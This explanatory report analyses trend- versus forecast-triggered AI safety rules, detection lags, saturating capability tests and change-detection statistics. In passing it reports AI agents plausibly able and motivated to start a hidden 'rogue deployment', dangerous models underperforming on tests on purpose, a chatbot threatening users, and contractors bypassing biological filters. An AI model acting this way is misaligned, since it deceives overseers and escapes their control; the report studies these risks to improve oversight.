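# Trend-triggered and forecast-triggered AI policy, and the cost of detection lag

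## What a policy trigger is and the two kinds compared here

A policy trigger is a condition that rule-makers set in advance and that sets off a stated action once it is met. In artificial intelligence (AI) policy, the condition usually concerns what a model can do. The action is usually a protection, such as tighter security around the model's files, limits on who may use it, or a halt to further development. Some triggers respond to an observed capability and others to a predicted one. Models improve from month to month, while testing them and building protections takes months, so the choice between the two kinds affects how long a dangerous capability exists before protections against it are in place.

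Suppose a rule requires stronger security once a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Drafters could word it in two ways. "Strengthen security when a test shows that a model can do this" is a trend-triggered rule, which takes effect only in response to signals already observed, such as a passed test, a crossed threshold or a measured growth rate. "Strengthen security when forecasters expect a model to do this within six months" is a forecast-triggered rule, which takes effect when a predicted future capability, or its predicted probability, passes a set value. Both wordings protect the same capability threshold, the level of ability at which the protection should be in place.

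Suppose a model first reaches the threshold on 1 September 2027. This is the crossing date, T, whether or not anyone knows the model has crossed. Testers need four months to establish that it has (the detection lag, D). The developer then needs six months to rebuild its security (the preparation time, M, which runs from the decision to act until the protection works). The total lag, τ, is D + M, or ten months. If the measured capability doubles every five months (the doubling time, d), the best model will be at 2^(τ/d) = 2^(10/5) = 4 times the threshold when the protection starts working.

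| Date | Best model, as a multiple of the threshold | Trend-triggered rule | Forecast-triggered rule, if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 0.44 | No action | Fires; security work starts |
| 1 September 2027 (T) | 1 | No action, since nobody has seen the crossing | Protection works |
| 1 January 2028 | 1.7 | Fires; security work starts | Protection in place |
| 1 July 2028 | 4 | Protection works | Protection in place |

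The last column depends on a correct forecast. If the forecasters had expected the crossing four months too late, on 1 January 2028, they would have started work in July 2027 and left the model exposed for four months. If they had expected it four months too early, the developer would have paid for four months of security with nothing yet to protect. If no model crossed the threshold in the period that matters, the forecast would be a false alarm. Trend-triggered rules also produce false alarms, such as when a model passes a test because it memorised similar tasks during training.

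### A trend line carried forward is a forecast

A trend-triggered rule uses a value from the past or present, while a forecast-triggered rule uses a value for a future date. A trailing growth rate ("capability doubled over the last five months") is an observed value, even though it describes change. Extending that trend to predict that capability will cross the threshold in September is a forecast, however solid the data behind it.

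On 1 March 2027, the model in the example is at 0.44 of the threshold. The time left before it reaches the threshold is d × log₂(1/0.44), where d is the doubling time. That is about 5.9 months if the doubling time stays at five months, and about 9.5 if it lengthens to eight. A six-month rule would therefore fire only under the five-month assumption, though the measurement is the same in both cases.

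A forecast depends as much on the shape of the curve as on its slope. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, had reported exponential growth in capabilities since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead fitted METR's data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that steepens and then flattens, and found that its steepest point had already passed. Progress later in 2026 did not slow the way their curve implied. But they meant only to show how much a forecast depends on the curve the forecaster picks, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and that narrower point still holds.

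### If-then commitments and tripwires

Trend-triggered rules entered AI policy mostly through the "if-then commitment". In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked for policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced quickly and relax if it slowed. Until regulation was ready, they wanted the large companies to promise specific safety measures that would apply if the companies found specific dangerous capabilities in their models. Anthropic published a policy along these lines in September 2023, and OpenAI did so in December.

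Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explained it to a wider audience in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The commitment has a fixed form, in which the developer promises to have risk mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if it needs the time. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire capability.

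In his worked example, the tripwire is a model whose coaching would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. This person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Once a model can provide such coaching, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer may store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

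Much of the appeal was political, because people who expect such a model within a year and people who never expect one can sign the same commitment. The second group expects it to require little beyond testing. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe the tests under such commitments as tripwires rather than forecasts, but add that the commitments only "partially escape" the reliance on prediction.

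Tripwires still depend partly on forecasts, as Karnofsky's own writing shows. Karnofsky (2024), *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, lists criteria for a good tripwire. One is that the threat carries a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage. Another is that the capability might emerge relatively soon, which is a forecast. Preparing for a tripwire also requires forecasting. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes a hypothetical company that expects tripwire capabilities in N years and must therefore staff its security teams now. OpenAI's 2023 policy, which the primer quotes, combined both triggers by stating that the company would harden its security if its models "reach (or are forecasted to reach)" a high level of risk.

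If a company prepares too late, it can still delay, as it promised. On the timeline above, a delay can cover M, because the developer holds the model back while it builds the protection, but it can't cover D, because the developer doesn't yet know that the model has crossed the threshold. To cover D, Karnofsky recommends a buffer, a safety margin that sets the trigger below the capability threshold. Anthropic's first policy set this margin at a sixfold increase in effective computing power and required a test at every fourfold increase. Any such figure depends on an assumption about how fast capability will rise between tests.

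Karnofsky also proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests a company could run in practice, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. Once a model succeeds at those, no practical test remains that could show it to be safe. He argues that the developer should then act on the strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that eleven companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic. Such frameworks later fed into regulation, including California's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a trigger firing in April 2026, when OpenAI's tests put GPT-5.5 in the company's "High" risk class for cyberattacks and OpenAI added safeguards and a vetted-access programme. That same month, the UK's AI Security Institute tested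 Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in two of ten. This triggered no commitment from Anthropic, because its policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

Where a threshold does exist, it can be harder to tell when a model has crossed it than early writing assumed. Anthropic (2026) reviewed two and a half years of its own policy and reported that preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It backed a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. In this report's terms, the detection lag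 had grown longer than the time between models. Anthropic applied the safeguards despite the uncertainty.

### The dispute over evidence

Governments have to decide how much evidence they need before they act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts that recommends no particular policy, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting may leave society exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes a stronger warning from the first edition of the international report, that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leap suddenly.

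The argument took its present shape around SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to write and follow safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because, he said, regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science, but he also said that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published around the same time by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt highly committal measures. Part of this case is hard to dispute, because a costly rule aimed at the wrong risk burdens useful work and protects nobody. The paper also called for a blueprint that matches policy responses to conditions that may arise. A 2024 commentary in Transformer, an AI policy publication, pointed out that this is very close to a set of if-then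 commitments.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that setting too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Companies disclose selectively; Microsoft, for example, never published an explanation of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure get overlooked, and a run of successes can hide the risk of an unprecedented failure, as nine successful shuttle launches did before the Challenger disaster. They also cite the tobacco industry, whose defenders asked Congress in 1965 to wait for better proof.

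The history of tobacco shows that some people ask for evidence in bad faith, but it doesn't show whether any given forecast about AI is sound. The shuttle example is a good argument against waiting for harm but a weaker one against waiting for a test result, because the shuttle's engineers had warnings and neglected them. Much of the disagreement is about whether observed damage or observed ability should count as evidence, and a tripwire already acts on observed ability, which comes earlier.

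The strongest objection to forecasts comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote as an opposing view. They argue that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from human-level AI. This is a serious problem for a rule triggered by the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, but less so for one triggered by a predicted test score, because forecasters can check those predictions every few months.

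In their reply, Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. They concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they see it as a reason not to delay process regulation, because registering models, commissioning outside risk assessments and reporting incidents improve that understanding. They answer the complaint that this burdens developers by noting that the largest ones have already promised to do much of it. That is a fair answer for those companies but a weaker one for other developers.

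The two camps nearly agree on the need for transparency and reporting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers widely agree, asks policymakers for transparency and for reporting that generates evidence. Such reporting shortens the detection lag, and both kinds of rule need it because forecasters and testers use the same measurements.

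The two kinds of trigger also overlap on the need to prepare early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) ties safety rules mainly to demonstrated capabilities and labour policy to observed economic effects, but adds that governments must build the means to respond beforehand. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise recommends preparing in advance for AI that speeds up AI research, then activating the measures as evidence emerges. In the worked example, a developer that had done most of the security work early and needed one month instead of six would cut the total lag from ten months to five, and the best model would be at twice the threshold instead of four times. Transformer raised the reverse concern, that a model could cross a tripwire and legislation could then take another 24 months. At a five-month doubling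 time, capability grows about 28-fold in that period.

Early preparation costs money, though, and someone has to decide which capability to prepare for and when to start. They have to decide before the crossing can be observed, so they must rely on a forecast even when the rule itself is trend-triggered.

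## The steps between a capability appearing and a rule taking effect

How early work has to start depends on how long each step takes between the crossing date and a working protection. Milton Friedman described the same problem in 1948 for governments trying to steady an economy. He split the delay into three parts: the time before anyone recognises the need for action, the time between recognising it and acting, and the time the action takes to have an effect. Economists now call these the recognition, decision and effect lags.

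The detection lag, D, is a recognition lag, and the preparation time, M, is an effect lag. D + M includes no decision lag because a trigger should settle the decision in advance, which is much of the reason for having a trigger. In practice, people may argue for weeks about whether the condition holds, and that time counts toward D because nobody has established the crossing until the argument ends. Friedman added that the recognition lag could be negative if forecasters predicted the need for action, but he thought their record was too poor to rely on. A forecast-triggered rule works only if AI forecasters do better than the economic forecasters he had in mind.

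### Gaps between tests, and tests that fall short

Because nobody tests continuously, a test detects that a model has crossed a capability threshold only some time after it happens. If tests come at a regular interval, the delay averages half that interval, so testing every six months delays detection by three months on average and six at worst. Real intervals are less regular. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its limited capacity may delay a measurement for some time after a model's release, or rule it out. When Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* drew on the page on 6 October 2026, the last logged update was from 8 May, a gap of about five months, or one full doubling in the worked example.

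A test run on time can also understate a model's abilities. Testers have to draw those abilities out, a process called elicitation, by trying different prompts and building software that lets the model run code and correct its own errors. A hurried setup produces a low score. To show what a model can't do, testers have to give it harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, warned in the 2025 talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that companies' public claims easily blur the difference between exploring a model's abilities and putting an upper bound on them. A company that cuts elicitation short finishes the test sooner but doesn't shorten the detection lag, because the crossing stays undetected until someone tests properly.

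### A mathematical model of detection

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how much delay imperfect tests cause. It ranks dangerous capabilities, and the tests for them, on a single scale of severity, y. The testers don't know an AI system's true level on this scale, y_t. The model assumes that a system fails every test above y_t, which rules out false alarms.

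Tests below y_t may or may not detect the ability. The sensitivity rate, r(y), is the rate at which testers detect that a system can reach level y, ignoring tests for higher levels. The testers' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects, so it is a lower bound on the true level.

For the estimate to come out at or below some level, every test between that level and the true one has to miss. Cut the stretch between them into thin slices of width Δu. The testers catch the system in a given slice with a probability of about r(u)Δu, so they miss it with a probability of about 1 − r(u)Δu. Multiplying the misses together and letting the slices shrink gives the distribution of the estimate:

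F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to y_t.

F(ŷ) is the chance that the estimate is no higher than ŷ. If the capability threshold is y*, the chance that testers have detected the crossing is 1 − F(y*).

Suppose the scale counts doublings of capability and r is a constant 0.5 per doubling. When the system is x doublings past the threshold, the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−0.5x), which is 39 percent after one doubling and 63 percent after two. It reaches 90 percent only after 4.6 doublings, when the system is at about 24 times the threshold. Converting doublings to months requires a doubling time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives four months for METR's original plot. The table also includes the five months from the worked example and a slower doubling time of eight months.

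| Chance of having detected the crossing | Doublings past the threshold | Months if d = 4 | Months if d = 5 | Months if d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 63% | 2 | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 18 | 23 | 37 |

With r constant at 0.5, the average detection lag is 1/r, or two doublings, which is ten months at a five-month doubling time. To average the four months allowed in the worked example, testers would need an r of 1.25, two and a half times as high.

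If r stayed at 0.5 per doubling, halving the doubling time would halve the detection lag in months, and testers would still catch the system at the same capability level. Six months of security work, however, would span twice as many doublings. But r probably wouldn't stay constant, because faster doubling would leave less time to write the harder tests needed for each level.

The simulations by Bova and colleagues show what happens when harder tests are missing. Capability rises by one level per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. A sensitive set of tests detected the crossing after half a step on average. A set a quarter as sensitive took 1.5 steps and missed just under 10 percent of crossings, which is about what a constant r of 0.5 implies. Bova and colleagues then cut the sensitivity to 0.1 from level 6 upwards, as if the evaluators had run out of resources for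 harder tests. The sensitive set still caught about nine crossings in ten, but the weaker set missed 40 percent. The weaker set's average lag fell to 1.27 steps, because the average includes only the crossings that testers eventually detect. A testing programme can therefore have a short average lag while missing a large share of crossings.

The position of a gap in testing matters too. If no tests cover the levels just above the threshold, testers cannot detect a crossing until systems reach the next block of tests. Concentrating the testing effort well past the threshold added about one step to the average lag and left testers with a poor idea of how dangerous systems were before they crossed. The results were worst when the threshold itself was beyond the point where testing thins out, and testers missed more than 80 percent of crossings. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a limited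 budget between tests near the current frontier, to track the trend, and tests at higher levels, to limit the lag.

Competition makes such gaps more likely. In the competition scenario, companies fund new tests generously at first, then cut back as the rewards of releasing quickly grow. The early tests stay accurate for a while, but systems then advance beyond what they can measure. Just past the threshold, the estimate falls far behind the true level, and the chance of detecting the crossing drops sharply. The tests' early accuracy makes this worse because it can persuade people that they understand the danger well.

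All these numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues tried to match their model to real evaluations, including METR's, and concluded that inferring r from published results is very hard. They also expect r to fall for the most dangerous systems if those learn to underperform on purpose. A constant r per doubling is a simplification even for harmless tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

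Paolo Bova's *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (2025) proposed a way to predict detection lags and illustrated it with METR's evaluations of long tasks. In the simulations, business as usual led to substantial lags when evaluators had limited budgets. Bova recommends wider use of METR's logistic estimator, which reduces these lags. The estimator fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of success at each task length and finds the length at which the curve passes 50 percent.

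Under the highest-level-detected rule, a level with no test can't be detected. A fitted curve uses every success and failure, so results from tasks on either side of a gap help estimate performance within it. But the curve needs failures as well as successes, and once a system passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate well where the curve turns down.

### Tests that models outgrow

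A test is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a popular exam for language models. The best model scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

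METR has the same trouble with harder tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* notes that the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of long tasks (eight hours or more) from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

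By 5 March this task set was nearly saturated too, according to Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at a five-month doubling time, so nobody could have established whether Opus 4.6 had crossed a 40-hour threshold, for example.

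More careful statistics don't remove the problem. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is six months of progress at a five-month doubling time. A rule triggered when a model reaches a set horizon therefore depends on the less stable estimate, but a rule triggered by the growth rate has its own delay, because a change of pace takes time to show in the data.

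METR released its next set of tasks on 20 November, more than eight months after Cotra's warning. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used the tasks to test public models on abilities that could speed up AI research and development (R&D). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks are much longer and more often open-ended. In one, Newsroom America reports, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. On that evidence, evaluators can't yet rely on the public models they test to write harder tests. Open-ended work also takes longer to score because a person has to judge it.

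Saturation matters most when a company's own safety finding depends on the tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that, with the tests saturated, the conclusion in Anthropic's previous report rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, kept the risk from automated research at "low". But Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

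Painter anticipated in 2025 that task-based tests would saturate. METR had spent months writing research tasks that took people a full working day, and models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Painter suggested basing triggers on other signals, such as incident reports or how much a company's own staff use its models. Those signals don't saturate in the same way, but they appear only after people have started using the model, so they can't give much warning before it crosses a capability threshold.

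### Models in use before release

Outside testers usually get a model when the public does, while the company may have been using it for some time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June summarises its first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Testing that waits for release can therefore miss the period in which a risk first appears.

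Some models never come out. Anthropic's August report describes an internal "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which the company had no plans to release and had not put through its full set of pre-deployment tests. Leaving such models out also distorts the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimated pace of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

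The length of D therefore depends on who runs the rule. A company that runs its own rule can test an internal model on the day training finishes. A regulator that relies on public information may have to wait for the model's release or the next report.

### Reporting dates

Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The August report covered the period to 15 July and came out 30 days later. Outside reviews took longer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes finished *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 20 October, even though they worked only from Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. METR, which had extensive non-public data, published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's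 Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, 113 days after the reporting period ended. METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though this is still disputed.

The wait is longest for a model that the company starts using just after a cutoff. The next cutoff may be six months away, publication takes another month, and an outside review like METR's takes nearly three more, so almost ten months could pass before an independent judgement appears. At a five-month doubling time, capability would have grown almost fourfold by then. System cards, the documents that Anthropic publishes with each release, shorten the wait for models that reach the public, and in October the company said it was also publishing more frequent reports on model behaviour. Neither sets a fixed limit on the wait for a model used only inside the company.

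### The decision

With a good trigger, the decision should take no time. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning as one obstacle. A team under deadline can dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then put its effort into justifying the dismissal, so quick detection does not bring protection any sooner.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It had a Claude model review that part of the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the review as saying the change "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Nobody has published how long the argument lasted.

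A company can also change the condition while it is deciding whether the condition has been met. Anthropic's trigger for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's account, its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, since the old wording was vague, but it also means Anthropic no longer has to decide whether its models meet the old condition.

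### Building the protection

The preparation time for strong security is the least documented step and may well be the longest. Company policies often base their security requirements on a ranking by RAND, a research institute, which Painter summarises. The lower levels match ordinary commercial practice. Level 3 should deter hacking groups without state backing. Higher levels aim to keep out states, and experts disagree about how far that is possible. Painter thought that the security some policies might call for once AI can automate AI research might not yet be technically achievable, so M is unknown for that tier.

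Small companies face a different difficulty. Some firms reach the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 people, and one person told Painter that meeting the requirements might mean stopping all the team's other work to build security. That is a large sacrifice to make on a forecast, but a company that waits until it crosses the threshold has to make it when a pause in research would hurt most. Painter expects developers to feel pressure at that point to break their own commitments because a competitor already has. A long preparation time therefore lengthens the delay and makes the company less likely to carry out the rule.

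Painter has also seen if-then commitments shorten M. Once a company's leaders realise that a lack of security could delay their next model, they hire security staff earlier. Better tools for small research teams would also help, because a firm that can buy most of its protection doesn't have to stop work to build it.

A protection can start working well after a company switches it on. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models until April 2026, according to The Next Web. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors who hired them didn't screen well enough to stop even the less capable kind of attacker in Anthropic's policy.

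The evidence suggests that the gap went unnoticed for at least most of that time. Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026 with the gap still open, and later admitted that the report had not considered these platforms. Logging was also off, so nobody could have found harmful exchanges without going back to the raw conversations. Anthropic later used a Claude model to search every message the contractors had sent. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the filters. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap probably did little harm, but Anthropic concluded that similar gaps were more likely to exist than it had thought, and it corrected its February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

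A second failure on the same platforms took much longer to notice than to contain. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work. The flaw had been exploitable for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

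## How long it takes to see that a trend has changed

A rule triggered by a growth rate usually relies on an average of recent measurements, which trails the latest value. The values in an N-month window are between 0 and N − 1 months old, so their mean age is (N − 1)/2 months. If the values follow a straight line, their average lags by that same amount. Capability that doubles at regular intervals follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a 12-month average of log capability lags by 5.5 months. At a five-month doubling time, that average corresponds to less than half the current capability.

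An exponential average gives weight α to the newest value and 1 − α to the previous average, so a value k months old has weight α(1 − α)^k. The lag equals the weighted mean age of the values, (1 − α)/α months, which is four months when α = 0.2. Setting α to 2/(N + 1) gives the same lag as an N-month moving average and, if the noise is independent from month to month, the same amount of noise. Changing the type of average therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between lag and noise.

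### Shorter windows and false alarms

Suppose the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.5, so the average monthly gain rises from 1/7 = 0.143 doublings to 0.286. Suppose also that the monthly gains are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2 doublings, and that a rule fires when the average gain over the last N months exceeds 0.214, the halfway point.

After the change, faster months replace slower ones in the N-month window one at a time, so the average takes about N/2 months to get halfway from the old rate to the new one. The noise in the average is 0.2/√N, so halving it requires a window four times as long.

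| Window | Months until the average reaches the halfway point | Chance of a false reading in a month when nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 27% |
| 6 months | 3 | 19% |
| 12 months | 6 | 11% |
| 24 months | 12 | 4% |

A three-month window picks up a change quickly, but it would also show a doubled pace in more than a quarter of the months in which the pace hadn't changed. These false readings come in runs because neighbouring windows share most of their data, so waiting for a second such reading helps less than it would if the readings were independent.

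### Trend-following in finance

Investors who trade on trends have faced this choice for decades. *Time Series Momentum* (Moskowitz, Ooi and Pedersen, 2012) tested a simple rule on 58 futures and forward contracts for shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. The rule is to buy whatever has risen over the past 12 months, bet against whatever has fallen, and reassess a month later. The paper found that returns tended to continue in the same direction for up to a year and then partly reverse. The strategy did best in extreme markets and profited from the crash of late 2008, but it lost heavily from March to May 2009, when prices turned.

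The S&P 500 index of US shares shows how such losses arise. It reached its low on 9 March 2009, but its 12-month return was still negative at the end of September. An investor following the 12-month rule would have bet against US shares until the end of October, when the index was about 53 percent above its low. With a three-month rule, the investor would have switched at the end of April, when the index was 29 percent above its low. But in 2010, an investor following the three-month rule would have bet against shares from the end of May to the end of September, while the index rose by about 5 percent. With the 12-month rule, the investor would have stayed invested throughout.

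Dashan Huang, Jiangyuan Li, Liyao Wang and Guofu Zhou later tested the assets one at a time in *Time Series Momentum: Is It There?* (2020) and found little evidence that an asset's return over the past year predicts its return the next month. The trend-following strategy made money, but about as much as one that bets on each asset's long-run average return. The finance record is therefore good evidence about lag, but much weaker evidence that a recent trend is the best guide to the future.

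### Page's CUSUM

With a fixed window, someone has to choose the length before knowing how large the change will be. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page, who worked on industrial quality control, proposed a method that adds up evidence for as long as it keeps favouring a change. It is called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. With the numbers above, it works like this:

1. Set out two hypotheses, an old pace of 0.143 doublings a month and a new pace of 0.286.
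2. Score each month with the logarithm of a ratio: how probable that month's gain is under the new pace, divided by how probable it is under the old one. For normally distributed gains, the score is 3.57 × (gain − 0.214), where 3.57 is the difference between the two paces divided by the variance, 0.143/0.04.
3. Add the score to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a set level, h.

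If four months bring gains of 0.10, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45 doublings, the totals after each month are 0, 0.48, 0.43 and 1.28. Without the reset to zero, several slow years would leave a large negative total, which a real acceleration would have to cancel out before anyone noticed it.

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, as false alarms become very rare, no such method can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than ln(γ)/I, and that CUSUM reaches this limit. Here γ is the average time between false alarms, and I is the information gained per observation, which is the average monthly score once the pace has changed. In this case I = (0.143)²/(2 × 0.04) = 0.255 per month.

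If policymakers accept one false alarm every ten years, γ is 120 months and the delay is 4.79/0.255, or about 19 months. Capability doubles about 5.4 times in that period, compared with 2.7 under the old trend, so the best model would be more than six times as capable as people expected. If they accept one false alarm every two years, the delay falls to about 12.5 months. The delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so accepting five times as many false alarms shortens it by only a third.

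These delays come from a first-order approximation that overstates them at these false-alarm rates. Setting h at ln(120), or 4.8, keeps false alarms well below one every ten years, at about one every 90 years. With a correction by the statistician David Siegmund, h = 2.7 is enough for one every ten years and h = 1.4 for one every two years.

| Accepted false alarms | Delay by Lorden's formula | Growth in that time | Growth the old trend implied | Delay with Siegmund's correction |
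|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 19 months | 5.4 doublings | 2.7 doublings | 10 months |
| One in two years | 12.5 months | 3.6 doublings | 1.8 doublings | 5 months |

Even ten months is optimistic for AI, because the calculation assumes that someone knows the old pace, the new pace and the noise, and has a fresh measurement every month. Smaller changes also take much longer to detect, because information grows with the square of the change's size. If the doubling time fell only from seven months to five, the corrected delay at one false alarm in ten years would be about two and a half years. Halving the noise would cut the delay for the original change from ten months to about four, a larger reduction than accepting five times as many false alarms would give.

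A forecast-triggered rule has the same delay, because forecasters usually start from the measured trend. In the earlier example, forecasters on 1 March 2027 expected the best model to cross the threshold in about six months, just as the security work was due to finish. If the doubling time had already halved from five months to 2.5 without anyone noticing, the model would cross in three months. The security work would then finish three months late, with the best model at about 2.3 times the threshold.

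### METR's revised doubling times

The estimated doubling time in METR's time-horizon series depends heavily on the window chosen. When METR first published the trend in March 2025, it reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and said the pace might have risen in 2024. In its January 2026 update, METR gave doubling times of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Over the ten-month total lag in the worked example, capability would grow about threefold at the slowest of these rates and elevenfold at the fastest.

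The shorter windows contain fewer models, so their estimates are less certain. METR gave a 95 percent interval of 107 to 161 days for the fit since 2023 and no interval for the fit since 2024.

Part of the apparent change came from the test. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 57 and 35 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. A rule that fired at any doubling time below 150 days would have fired in January 2026 because METR had changed its tasks, not because of a new model. The alarm might still have been right, since METR considers the new tasks an improvement.

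The difficulty scale may also create an apparent acceleration, because it contains the easy stretch that Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes. METR estimates time horizons of under four minutes for GPT-4 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The leading models therefore crossed that stretch in about two years, and some of the speed-up measured over that period may reflect how easy those tasks were. ErnestScribbler's robustness check couldn't test whether METR's stronger human testers tended to get the harder tasks. If they did, the human timings would be biased and the true doubling time could differ from the estimate.

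A change detector also needs regular measurements. Each one takes METR at least one to two weeks, and its log has no time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had affected earlier results. Anyone running a CUSUM on this series would have had to recompute the running total, and would then have had too little data from May onward.

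### A speed-up that took about 20 months to report

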